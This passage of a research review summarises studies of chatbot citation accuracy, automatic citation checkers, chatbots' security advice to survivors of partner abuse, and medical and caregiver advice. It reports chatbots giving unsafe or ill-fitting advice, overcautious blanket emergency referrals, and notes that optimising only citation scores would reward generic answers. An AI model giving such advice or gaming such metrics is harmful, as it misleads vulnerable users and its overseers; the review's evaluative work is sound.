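Other studies report failure rates from a few per cent of citations to most of them, partly because they define failure differently. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) examined 4,863 citations by three open models that were answering unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of the identifiers led nowhere. A model judge read the titles and abstracts of the real papers and found that 37.4% supported the statement, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. The failure rate is therefore about 16% if partial support is acceptable and 63% if it is not. A second judge put the share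 without any support at 10.6%. Some of the cited papers were off topic. For example, one model gave a roughly correct figure for a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, count a citation as a failure only if the page contradicts the answer. A page that does not mention the fact is not a failure, and the rates are much lower, from 1.0% to 9.4% of answers across seven model set-ups. The questions were about facts that had recently changed, such as which club a footballer plays for.

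The study also found that models often cite pages they have not opened. With its own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three GPT-5.6 models, wrote 53.6% of its answers from the short extracts on the search results page. Across the seven set-ups, 6.4% of answers written from these extracts had a citation that contradicted them, compared with 2.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

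The rate of unsupported citations also depends on whether a study counts statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and found that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. If an answer contains five independent statements, each with a 30% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

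Even studies of the same kind of system with similar questions can disagree. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-level research tasks, where 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their statements. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same set and got 39% to 77% for the proprietary models. The models and the checking methods both differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

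In systems with several agents, a sentence can also lose its source before it reaches the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts copied from a single page had lost context they needed. When the same agent summarised all the pages from one search, 62.0% of its sentences had an error. The agent that assembles the final text introduced 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports. About 31% of its errors were unsupported content, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The errors were labelled automatically, and these labels matched the final human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62.

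### The kind of page a chatbot cites

A page can support a sentence and still be a poor source for it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) therefore assessed both the type of each source and whether it supported the sentence citing it. The study used 11,200 questions, 400 from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The fields included medicine, law, programming and personal finance. Ten search-based models from five providers each answered every question, producing 112,000 answers. The researchers were able to download 58% of the distinct pages cited, which gave them 761,495 pairs of a citing sentence and a cited page.

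A model judge classified each pair, and the researchers turned the results into three scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

| Score | What it tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether the sentence reflects the content of the page | 30.6% |
| Suitability | Whether this type of source is credible enough for the field | 27.1% |
| Alignment | Whether the purpose of the page fits what the user wants to know | 5.1% |

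A personal blog might meet the suitability criterion for a cooking question but not for a medical one. A promotional page fails the alignment criterion if the user asked for a fact. The judge's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (kappas from 0.788 to 0.879).

Distortion in the ordinary sense was uncommon, although the paper's abstract describes the fidelity failures as citations that "distort their sources". Most sentences were either fully supported by the cited page or had no basis in it. The failures are therefore mostly cases where a real page lacks the content the chatbot attributes to it. The score does not show how many of those pages were on the topic.

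Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of the citations and company pages 21.1%, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 8.8% for research. The models that cited better types of source often reported them less accurately. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official sources and failed on suitability in 8.0% of cases, but on fidelity in 42.3%. Claude Haiku failed on suitability in 30.1% of cases and on fidelity in 12.3%. Models from the same provider had similar results, and Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variation in the three scores to the provider. They suspect that the search systems behind the models cause these differences, but they could not observe those systems directly.

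A user cannot see differences in citation fidelity from the answer alone. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all of those citations passed the fidelity check. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed it.

Failing on one score did not predict failing on the others. If the three scores were independent, 0.42% of citations would fail all of them (0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051), which is the share the researchers found. But because answers contain several citations, most users will see at least one failure. Between 71.3% and 96.1% of answers had one, depending on the model.

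Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because many of the pages they could not download were forums. That is plausible for suitability but less so for fidelity, since the models that relied on less suitable pages often reported them more accurately. The suitability score depends only on the type of source and the field, so an official health page scores high on a medical question even if it does not address what the user asked.

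### Where automatic checkers fail

Most of these figures depend on a model judge, and the judges have particular trouble with on-topic pages. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, built a test from a long report on subjects ranging from beekeeping to black holes. They altered about 60% of its cited claims, for instance by changing a date or reversing a cause and its effect. One altered sentence calls the Taylor series, a way to approximate functions in calculus, a finite sum. The textbook page it cites is relevant but does not support the sentence, because it correctly defines the series as infinite.

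To prepare the correct labels, six models rated 624 pairs of a sentence and a page for relevance and support, and a person reviewed all 1,248 decisions. The models disagreed on 263 of the relevance decisions but only 115 of the support decisions. They disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on topic but factually wrong, as in the calculus example. This is because the instructions base relevance both on whether the page discusses the same topic and on whether it provides supporting information. The calculus page does the first but not the second, so either label is defensible.

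Leung and colleagues then compared eight judges with the reviewed labels. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the plain reversals. But they also rejected many good citations, from 18.3% with GPT-5.4-mini to 47.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. If 80 of 100 citations are good, a judge that rejects all 20 bad ones and 47% of the good ones will report about 58 failures instead of 20. The judges may also catch fewer bad citations when the cited page does not mention the claim, because most of the alterations put a plain error into the sentence.

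To measure how much the choice of checker matters, Goo and colleagues gave five checkers the same answers from scientific research agents. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The researchers also compared three of the checkers' decisions on 300 cited sentences. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, pairs of checkers scored 0.90 to 0.96 for supported citations, but only 0.27 to 0.30 for unsupported ones. Two checkers can therefore report similar rates and still flag mostly different sentences.

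The researchers think that much of the increase from 3% to 18% comes from strict checkers that reject good citations. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, the strictest checker recognised only 25% of the supporting passages. If it had done equally badly on the agents' answers, it would have flagged at least 75% of the citations, but it flagged no more than 18%. Its accuracy must have differed greatly between the two kinds of text, so the SciFact result cannot show how many of its flags on the agents' answers were wrong.

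Unsupported citations were hardest to catch when the cited passage was on the topic. Goo and colleagues set one checker's threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations when the wrong passages were easy distractors from the same paper. At the same threshold, the checker caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, where the passage is on the topic but does not support the specific claim. A stricter threshold catches more of these, but it also flags more good citations for people to review.

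*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal citations when it tested 14 model configurations on citations of real court cases. The models caught nearly all of the easy mismatches between a case and the statement it was cited for, but their detection rate was 16 to 63 percentage points lower on the hard ones. They often recognised that a case was on the right legal topic without checking that it supported the statement. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the faulty citations to specific passages of court opinions. When instructed to rely on the text of the page, models caught more mismatches but also raised more false alarms.

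An automatic scorer that works well on one dataset may fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight scorers by AUROC on four datasets in which people had marked whether the evidence supported each sentence. AUROC is the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. One scorer, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, was the best on a dataset of short claims, at 0.90, but fell to 0.53 on long answers from a second dataset. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning and wording, was the best on those answers, at 0.91. Answer length does not fully explain the reversal, because the first scorer was the best again on a different set of long answers.

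BERTScore's success on that dataset doesn't show that it is reliable for on-topic pages. It can reach 0.91 only if the dataset's unsupported sentences mostly resemble their evidence less than the supported ones do. But a page about VPN encryption closely resembles a sentence about what a VPN hides, whether or not the page supports the sentence.

Choosing the scorer with the best average on the other datasets did not work either. On the dataset left out, that scorer averaged 0.172 below the best one. MiniCheck, a model built for checking support, was the safest single choice, averaging 0.044 below the best scorer. A general chatbot used as a judge did not fall to chance level, but it was not always the best and cost about 100 times as much. Researchers therefore have to test a scorer against human labels on the kind of answer they plan to grade before they can trust it.

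### Supported answers that settle nothing

Even a perfect checker would not detect a generic answer. In the VPN example, suppose the chatbot replaces its first statement with "A VPN encrypts your internet traffic" and keeps the same link. The page supports this statement, so recall rises from 50% to 75% and precision from 75% to 100%. But the reader no longer learns whether a VPN hides the history from relatives. Developers who train a chatbot only to raise these two scores would reward this change.

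In scientific work too, a model's sources can support its claims just as often even when it cites fewer of the expected papers. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write briefs on the questions behind 63 research papers, using either the references from those papers or the results of its own search. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each source, the sources supported 58% of its cited claims in both conditions. But it cited only 40% of the papers on the original reference lists when it did its own search, compared with 60% when it received them directly. Chaganti calls these shares citation recall, which measures how much of the expected evidence the model cites, not how many of its statements have support. A paper's reference list is only a rough guide to the right evidence, but the support score alone did not show this difference.

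Xu and colleagues try to correct some of the faults of a plain support score. They point out that a science-fiction script may support a sentence about inertia, although a physics book would be a better source. Their method also gives the judge the user's question, the whole answer and the retrieved pages that the chatbot did not cite. The judge's scores for single statements correlated at 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for the best version of the usual automatic method. But the ratings still concern the citations, so a statement about encryption with an excellent source can get full marks in an answer that never addresses the family computer.

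One question in the hypospadias study was what to do if a child has difficulty or pain when urinating after the operation. This can be a sign of an emergency, such as a blocked catheter. Kang and colleagues report that OpenEvidence replied with an academic list of possible causes and did not treat the problem as a possible emergency. They did not test whether its references supported that list. Even if every reference did, parents would not have learned from the answer that their child might need urgent care.

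## Security advice that does not fit the threat

Security advice works against some attackers and not others. A new password keeps out a stranger who bought the old one, but not a partner who shares the account. Specialists therefore start with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what that person can already access. If a chatbot skips this step, all of its advice can be sound and still leave the user exposed.

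In two studies of chatbots' security advice, researchers graded the answers by hand and found many faults. In a third study, which tested newer chatbots, language models did most of the grading, and the best chatbot did well on almost every question. Much of the difference in results may come from how the studies define a good answer.

### Nine hundred common questions

In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (2025), Prakash, Lee and colleagues tested versions of GPT, Llama and Gemini on 900 questions in seven areas of security, taken from the FAQ pages of consumer safety organisations and companies. They judged the answers against authoritative sources they found for each question. Many everyday security questions need an explanation or instructions, not just a denial, unlike the false claims that Chen and colleagues tested.

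The researchers looked at accuracy, thoroughness, relevance and directness. Directness covers a fault that the other three can miss. If someone asks where to report a phishing email, a reply that spends two paragraphs defining phishing before giving the right address is accurate, thorough and relevant, but the user has to search for the answer. If the reply left out the address altogether, it would be generic.

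*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models handled general questions well but often gave inaccurate or incomplete answers to more complex ones. NYU's summary of the earlier study lists outdated guidance, wrong steps in instructions, too many recommendations of security products, and exaggerated claims about what a technology can do. The last two easily occur together, because a chatbot that overrates VPNs will recommend one for problems that a VPN does not solve.

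FAQ questions are tidy because the organisation that wrote them already knew the answers, but people in trouble describe a situation, often without knowing which technology is involved.

### Questions about an abusive partner

In technology-facilitated abuse, someone uses phones, accounts, trackers or home devices to watch, harass or control another person, often a partner. The attacker may live with the victim, know the passwords and pay the phone bill, so security advice meant to keep out strangers often fails. Specialist clinics help with such cases, but Prakash and colleagues know of only three in the United States. Some survivors may ask a chatbot first. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends one, called Ruth.

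The researchers gathered 1,183 questions from academic papers, Reddit and Quora, and kept 385 that involved an intimate partner and asked for technical help with this kind of abuse. They sampled 193 of these to cover 17 types of abuse and 28 ways of carrying it out. Some of the 193, such as a request for spyware that works on a recent iPhone, seemed to come from would-be abusers. The main results concern the other 139.

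Two of the four chatbots were general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, serve people facing partner violence and run on Claude and GPT respectively. Each chatbot answered each question once, with no follow-up. The study used four criteria:

- Accuracy: how far the information is verifiably correct and relevant.
- Completeness: how far the answer includes everything needed to address the question.
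- Safety: whether anything in the answer could endanger the survivor who follows it.
- Actionability: how confident survivors would feel about following the advice, and how difficult they would find it.

Two researchers rated accuracy and completeness as "completely", "partially" or "minimally", and safety as "safe" or "not safe". They consulted about three trusted sources per question, such as advice from domestic violence organisations or the documentation for a particular spyware product. Survivors judged actionability.

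By this standard, 81% of the responses were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. With unsafe answers included, 86% of the 268 graded responses had at least one fault. The faulty answers were not necessarily useless, since most were at least partially complete and a single missing point was enough for an answer to count as faulty.

To check their agreement, the two researchers first graded 30 responses independently. Kappa was 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety. For accuracy, both rated all 30 "completely accurate", which leaves kappa undefined because chance agreement is also 100%. In the full results, GPT-4o had the fewest accuracy faults, but 44% of its answers still had them. At that rate, the chance of a random sample of 30 containing no inaccurate answers is less than one in ten million. Either the 30 were unusual or the researchers became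 stricter later. They reviewed each other's later ratings, but the study gives no real measure of how often two experts would independently call the same answer inaccurate.

### A VPN against spyware

GPT-4o recommended a VPN in eight answers about spyware on a phone. But a VPN does not remove spyware, which can read messages and record the screen before the VPN encrypts anything.

One Reddit user wrote that an ex kept trying to break into their accounts. GPT-4o suggested a VPN because it can mask the user's IP address. A VPN can do that, but an ex who can guess the password doesn't need the address. The fact about IP addresses is generic, since it holds whether or not the ex gets in. Recommending a VPN for this reason is worse than generic, because it implies protection that the user will not have.

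All four chatbots gave security advice that did not fit the threat. The table shows the most common examples, which would be reasonable against some other threat.

| Advice | Situation in which the chatbots gave it | Why it does not fit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a VPN | Spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment | It does not remove spyware, lock anyone out or stop messages | 21 |
| Secure the Wi-Fi | An abuser in the same home, or spyware | The abuser may share the network or already be on the device | 19 |
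| Change passwords | Online harassment | The harasser can post or send messages without access to the account | 16 |
| Change passwords | Shared accounts | The abuser may control the account | 11 |

Prakash and colleagues count all of these as inaccuracies, because their definition of accuracy includes relevance. Other statements were false in any context. In ten cases, for instance, the chatbots described static on the line, odd text messages or similar signs as evidence of spyware, but the researchers have not found such signs reliable in their clinic work.

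A second analysis suggests that GPT-4o often gave the same advice whatever the threat was. The researchers used a model to extract every recommendation from the answers and software to group similar ones. GPT-4o's tips for finding and removing spyware appeared in its answers to over 56% of the questions about spyware, keyloggers and screen recorders. They also appeared in its answers to more than 60% of the questions about hidden listening devices and shared cloud storage, where they do not help. The second figure may somewhat overstate the problem because a question could have several labels, so one about a shared cloud account might also have mentioned spyware.

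### Missing steps and missing warnings

The advice was more often incomplete than wrong. Among the error patterns for which the paper gives counts, instances of missing guidance add up to 359, missing or inadequate safety warnings to 252, and inaccuracies to 97.

The chatbots' advice on removing spyware was correct but incomplete. They usually recommended backing up the phone, resetting it to factory settings and not restoring the backup. None of them mentioned that spyware can survive a reset if someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions (known as rooting or jailbreaking) and installed the spyware in the system area. They also left out a simple way to check for this, which is to see whether banking apps run, since they often will not on such a phone. Nor did they explain that restoring photos and contacts is generally safe, while restoring apps can bring the spyware back. Each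 omission occurred in 33 to 49 cases.

These details matter to the survivor because they determine whether the phone is clean. But few people outside a specialist clinic would know the banking-app test, and an answer that omitted it did not "completely" satisfy the criterion. The 81% therefore measures the chatbots against a specialist's best answer, not against the websites, friends or helplines that a survivor might otherwise consult.

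A more specific answer can be more dangerous, even if it is true and settles the technical question. For example, clear steps for deleting spyware may work, but the abuser may then notice that the reports have stopped. The most common safety fault was failing to warn users not to alert the abuser while collecting evidence (88 cases), followed by failing to warn that changes to devices or accounts could lead the abuser to escalate (80 cases).

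### Chatbots built for survivors

The two specialist chatbots, Aimee and Ruth, did no better overall than the general ones. Experts rated 88% of Aimee's answers incomplete and 74% unsafe. The unsafe share was the highest of any chatbot, while GPT-4o's was the lowest at 54%. Ruth had the highest share of answers with accuracy faults, at 62%, although it did better than Claude on safety.

The researchers tested the chatbots under different conditions. They graded GPT-4o on all 139 questions but the others on only 43, so a single answer changes the rate for Claude, Ruth or Aimee by more than two percentage points. They asked GPT-4o and Claude to act as an advocate and put the survivor's safety first. To get past the specialist chatbots' opening questions, they said that the user was currently safe and that the guidance would not put the user at risk. They also told Ruth that the user was on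 a secure device that nobody could monitor. A chatbot given these assurances had less reason to warn about monitoring and retaliation, but the experts still marked it down for missing warnings.

This could partly explain Aimee's poor safety result, though it is a weaker explanation for errors such as recommending VPNs. The study gives no evidence that building a chatbot for this field made its technical advice more accurate. Because both products are closed, the researchers could not tell how much the developers had changed the underlying models.

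### What survivors thought of the answers

Experts can judge whether advice is correct, but not whether a frightened person with little money could follow it. Prakash and colleagues therefore surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. They screened 1,133 people on the research platform Prolific, asking about bad experiences with technology in general to avoid prompting reports of abuse. Each participant then rated five answers, drawn from the four chatbots' replies to 45 of the questions.

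Most ratings were favourable. Participants were at least somewhat confident about following Claude's and Aimee's advice in more than 87% of ratings, and Ruth's in 72%. On a scale from 0 to 3, Aimee had the highest average confidence (2.35) and the lowest difficulty (0.83). Its lead over Claude and GPT-4o could have been due to chance, but Ruth was clearly behind, with 1.98 for confidence and 1.28 for difficulty.

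Survivors felt most confident about the chatbot whose answers the experts most often called unsafe. They also did not give higher ratings to the answers in which experts found no fault, although there were only 22 of these. Users apparently cannot be relied on to notice that something is missing. Participants also disagreed a good deal among themselves, perhaps because a step that is easy for one person can be impossible for another.

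Participants' comments show what made the advice hard to use. They mentioned technical difficulty 92 times, fear of escalation 72 times, and money 43 times. The fear of escalation supports the experts' demand for warnings. GPT-4o suggested a separate phone plan, but one participant pointed out that a spouse who pays the bills would want to know why.

Participants also complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming, and 41 of those complaints concerned Ruth. Ruth starts every reply with a standard text about private browsing, closing the tab and making a donation. One reply to a question about a spying spouse was 692 words long. A participant called its advice "just too many and overwhelming" and said its opening was irrelevant to the question.

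An answer that included everything the experts listed as missing would be even longer than the replies participants already found too long. The researchers suggest warnings tied to the particular question instead of a standard preamble, but they have not tested this with users. The survey also measured only how people expected to cope with advice for someone else's situation, and none of them followed the advice.

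### Real prompts and newer models

For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took real users' questions from WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million chatbot conversations. They used language models as classifiers to find 14,727 English prompts about security and privacy, which they sorted into nine categories. Many prompts asked for code or other writing, so two researchers read 1,659 prompts to find 270 that sought advice, 30 in each category. Five models then answered each of these 270 prompts ten times.

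For each prompt, GPT-5.5-pro and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted a checklist, and two researchers merged the drafts. Three models then scored the answers from 1 to 10, using the checklist as a guide. A score of 7 or 8 meant "good enough but could be improved". Since models can score their own answers too highly, the researchers averaged the three scores.

| Model | Average score | Prompts with an average of at least 7 | Prompts answered consistently |
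|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

The 98% is a share of prompts, not of answers. A prompt passes if its ten answers average at least 7, so nine answers that score 8 and one that scores 3 would pass with an average of 7.5, even though the tenth answer would serve its user poorly.

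The gap between the commercial and open models also has more than one possible cause. By default, GPT, Gemini and Claude could search the web and reason before answering, while Qwen and Llama ran without web search. Many of the worst answers concerned a single precise fact that a search could have settled. For example, Llama 4 wrongly stated that Google Workspace can automatically delete the accounts of inactive users. It also once mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

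One of the published checklists illustrates how the scoring treats generic answers. A user asked whether phishing sites commonly use addresses such as "paypal.com.loginasdfhk.com". The first of the eight items requires a direct yes, and the second requires the reason, which is that the real domain is the last part, "loginasdfhk.com". A reply that described phishing, mentioned lookalike addresses and advised the user to go to PayPal's site directly would not answer the question, but it would meet four of the eight items, those on practical advice, related tricks, accuracy and clarity. The judges did not simply count items, so they could have given such a reply a low score, but the checklist alone did not require it.

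The checklists may also omit points that the models tend to miss. If neither drafting model included the fact that spyware can survive a factory reset, the checklist would lack it unless one of the two researchers added it. Kim and colleagues warn that such gaps would make the scores too low, because answers get no credit for covering a missing point. The gaps could just as easily make the scores too high, because answers lose no credit for leaving out the same point.

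The researchers checked the scores by reading 2,700 answers, the ten highest-scored and ten lowest-scored from each judge for each model and category. This can confirm that very good and very bad answers differ, but it does not test the middle of the scale, including the cutoff at 7 on which the 98% figure depends.

### When the same prompt gets a different answer

To measure consistency, the judges extracted the sentences that supported each checklist item. Another model then compared the extracts from every pair of the ten answers and estimated to what extent each followed from the other. A prompt counted as consistent if the average over its 45 pairs was above 0.5. The instructions limited each extract to the first ten words of its sentence, so the comparison may have missed details later in the sentence.

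Some of these high-scoring answers were more specific than others. A user asked for the recommended default Linux permissions, which control who can read or change files and directories. Two of Gemini's answers gave the same defaults and scored at least 9, but only one added stricter settings for private data. Someone who applied the defaults to a folder of personal documents could let other accounts on the computer read it.

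The shorter answer was not at fault, though, because the user had asked for the defaults and wanted a succinct reply. The stricter settings were a useful extra, but would have been essential if the user had mentioned private files. An answer can score high with or without an important detail, and a difference of this kind doesn't show that the less specific answer was generic.

Other answers contradicted each other. In one example, the user believed that a site must be safe because it uses HTTPS. In one run, Claude said that HTTPS guarantees encryption and also confirms which domain the user has reached. In another, it said that HTTPS means only encryption. Claude correctly told the user in both runs that the site could still be a scam, so the contradiction did not affect the main point. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the inconsistent prompts produced contradictions and how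 many produced answers that differed only in specificity.

Llama 4 was the most consistent model and also the worst. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to check whether an answer is good, as the repeated wrong answers that Chen and colleagues found had already suggested. Vague answers may even score better on consistency, because they contain few details that could differ.

### Faulty in 81% of cases, good in 98%

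The 81% of faulty answers and GPT 5.5's 98% come from different grading standards, so they do not establish rapid progress. Models have changed since GPT-4o, but the two figures could describe answers of much the same quality. A reply that removes most spyware but omits the banking-app test is only partially complete by the first standard, yet it could score 8 and count as good by the second. To separate better models from easier grading, the same experts would have to grade newer models on the survivors' questions. Prakash and colleagues have published the questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers could try this.

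*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It tested 18 models on 450 questions adapted from Reddit posts. Experienced security researchers developed the scoring checklists, sometimes starting from a model's draft, and a second expert reviewed each one. A model then scored the answers. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with the experts' own, and at 0.96 for the factual points alone.

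| Study | Questions | Models | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* | 900 from FAQ pages | GPT, Llama, Gemini | Researchers with authoritative sources | Recurring faults, mainly on complex questions |
| Prakash and colleagues | 139 about abuse by a partner | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ruth, Aimee | Two researchers with trusted sources | 81% of answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete |
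| Kim and colleagues | 270 prompts from chatbot users | Five, including GPT 5.5 and Llama 4 | Three models, with checklists that models drafted | 98% of prompts good for GPT 5.5, 47% for Llama 4 |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | 450 adapted from Reddit | 18, including GPT 5.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 | One model, with checklists that experts developed | Average score 82%, with 14% of answers below 65% |

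The *HelpBench* average is less impressive than it sounds, because answers also earn points for avoiding harmful statements and faults. In the paper's only fully scored example, 18 of the 43 points are for avoiding them, so a blank reply would get 42%.

One question came from a user who moved sensitive files into an encrypted vault and then shredded the vault. This method is flawed because moving a file into the vault leaves a recoverable copy outside it. The models tended to explain correctly why encrypted vaults are useful without mentioning the copy, and they scored 53% on average. The printed example response called the method "thorough" and still received 55.8%.

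*HelpBench* also shows that one of the faults from the abuse study was still common in 2026. When a user asked how to remove spyware, most of the models gave technical instructions without acknowledging that removing it suddenly could provoke physical violence. Another user wanted to hide their location from an abuser, and one model suggested going to a shop in disguise because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Yet the average score for harassment questions was 82%, the same as for the whole set, so the topic average does not reveal either failure.

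## Background information in place of a recommendation in medical advice

A medical answer can be free of errors and still give the patient no advice. In *A vignette-based evaluation of ChatGPT's ability*, Nastasi, Courtright and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT 96 short messages in which invented patients asked what they should do. Of the answers, 93 (97%) were clinically appropriate, meaning they did not clearly violate a guideline. But only 44 (46%) gave a recommendation for the patient who had asked, while 18 (19%) gave one for patients in general and 34 (35%) gave none.

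These answers date from February 2023 and came from the first version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, so the rates are out of date. The coding is still useful because it records whether an answer is acceptable separately from whether it gives advice.

### Three questions in 96 versions

The 96 messages were versions of three questions, 32 of each. The researchers varied the patient's age, race, gender and insurance, and one medical detail that should affect the advice:

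- Should I have my lipids (blood fats) checked in the next month? The patient either had no medical conditions or had many, including a past heart attack.
- Should I go to the emergency room? The patient had either burning chest pain after spicy food or crushing pain that spread down the left arm.
- Should I continue aggressive care or choose a more palliative approach, which concentrates on relieving symptoms? The patient had severe heart failure, with either a good prognosis and a possible heart transplant or a poor prognosis and no transplant.

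Two physicians coded each answer as giving no recommendation, a general recommendation or a specific one. An answer gave no recommendation if it contained only background information or told the patient to speak to a clinician. A general recommendation proposed a course of action for a broad group of patients. A specific recommendation told the individual patient what to do, for example "Yes, you should go to the ER."

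| Question | No recommendation | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipid check | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Chest pain | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Heart failure | 32 | 0 | 0 |

The type of recommendation depended almost entirely on the question, so a different mix of questions would have produced a different figure from the 35% reported. The 35% is therefore not a general rate at which ChatGPT withheld advice.

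All 32 answers about heart failure counted as appropriate, although none helped the patient choose. They described palliative care in broad terms, sometimes explained how it differs from hospice care, and recommended talking to a clinician. No guideline forbids this, and an answer that doesn't recommend a particular option is unlikely to violate one, so it will pass if appropriateness is the only criterion.

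The chest-pain answers gave specific recommendations but barely tailored them to the patient's symptoms. ChatGPT recommended emergency care in all 32, including those to patients with burning pain after a spicy meal. The physicians coded these answers as specific because they told the patient what to do, but the advice was nearly the same for both kinds of pain. Nastasi and colleagues considered some of the answers overcautious and warned that such advice could crowd emergency departments and lead to needless bills.

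ChatGPT never asked a follow-up question, but it did respond to one personal detail, the patient's insurance, which 37 answers mentioned. It told an uninsured 25-year-old with crushing chest pain to go to a community clinic or the emergency department, but told the same patient, when insured, to go only to the emergency department. The physicians judged three answers inappropriate, including the one to the uninsured patient. The other two were too general. One recommended regular lipid checks for every adult, and the other recommended emergency care for any chest pain.

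### Advice that overlooks what the asker said

People who look after a relative with dementia often describe their situation at length. *Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT Responses to Dementia Caregivers’ Questions* (Aguirre, Hilsabeck and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 60 of their Reddit posts, some of them over 500 words long. Three clinicians scored each answer out of five.

| Point | What earned it | All 60 answers | The 20 about driving |
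|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | No false information | 56 | 20 |
| Interpretation | Understood the main need and did not repeat strategies already tried | 47 | 13 |
| Application | Suggested tangible actions | 54 | 17 |
| Synthesis | Suggested further help where needed, such as a support group | 58 | 20 |
| Comprehensiveness | Covered most of what the clinicians would have advised | 38 | 14 |

All 20 answers on driving were factually correct, but seven lost the point for interpretation. Across all topics, 13 answers (22%) lost it because they recommended something the caregiver had already tried or missed a detail that affected the advice. One suggested a short hospital stay for a person who was already in hospital. Another did not recognise that the "home" in the post was a nursing home. Answers also left out follow-up steps. For example, ChatGPT might recommend a driving test without explaining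 what to do if the relative refused to take it.

The clinicians still thought the answers were good overall. No answer scored below three points, 26 scored all five, and the clinicians considered none harmful. A caregiver who had tried nothing yet could have used most of the advice. But a suggestion that has already failed doesn't help the caregiver, even if it is sound for other families.

A study of advice on giving up smoking measured more directly whether the answers changed with the person. In *ChatGPT-4's Consistency, Specificity, and Inclusion of Behavior Change Techniques*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 short descriptions of smokers in Traditional Chinese. These covered every combination of two age groups, three levels of nicotine dependence, and being ready or not ready to quit. GPT-4 answered them in October 2023. Two coders listed the themes in each answer, and the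 researchers compared pairs of answers by Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (themes in both answers / themes in either answer)

If one answer covers medication, family support and a quit date, and another covers medication, family support and exercise, they share two of four themes, so the distance is 0.5. Answers that cover identical themes have a distance of 0.

The median distance between answers to smokers who differed only in readiness to quit was 0.58, compared with 0.44 for age and 0.40 for dependence. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to readiness and age more than to dependence. But when they asked simple questions ten times each in another part of the study, the median distance between answers to the same question was 0.50. Changing the smoker's age or dependence altered the advice no more than asking again did. This comparison is rough because the repeated questions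 were different and did not describe a smoker in as much detail. To measure tailoring properly, the researchers needed to repeat each of the 12 descriptions too.

The comparison with a US clinical guideline is easier to interpret. The guideline advises caution with medication for adolescents and higher doses of nicotine replacement for heavily dependent smokers. GPT-4 recommended medication in all 12 answers without cautioning any of the six adolescents about it. It did not suggest a higher dose or a combination of products to any of the four most dependent smokers. It also gave all six people who were not ready to quit the same main components, including a quit plan, as those who were ready.

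When the team gave the model longer descriptions of about 150 words, it used some of the details. It mentioned a smoker's son with asthma as a reason to quit, and pointed a smoker on a low income to free services. Each answer used an average of ten recognised techniques for changing behaviour. The reviewers also marked several pieces of advice as vague. For example, the model suggested setting a definite date for quitting, which the reviewers would have tied to a birthday or wedding anniversary. They also wanted the advice to a woman to mention dry skin and damage to her looks. Matching the dose to the level of dependence is more useful than a remark about skin, because the dose affects the treatment and the remark may only make the answer seem personal.

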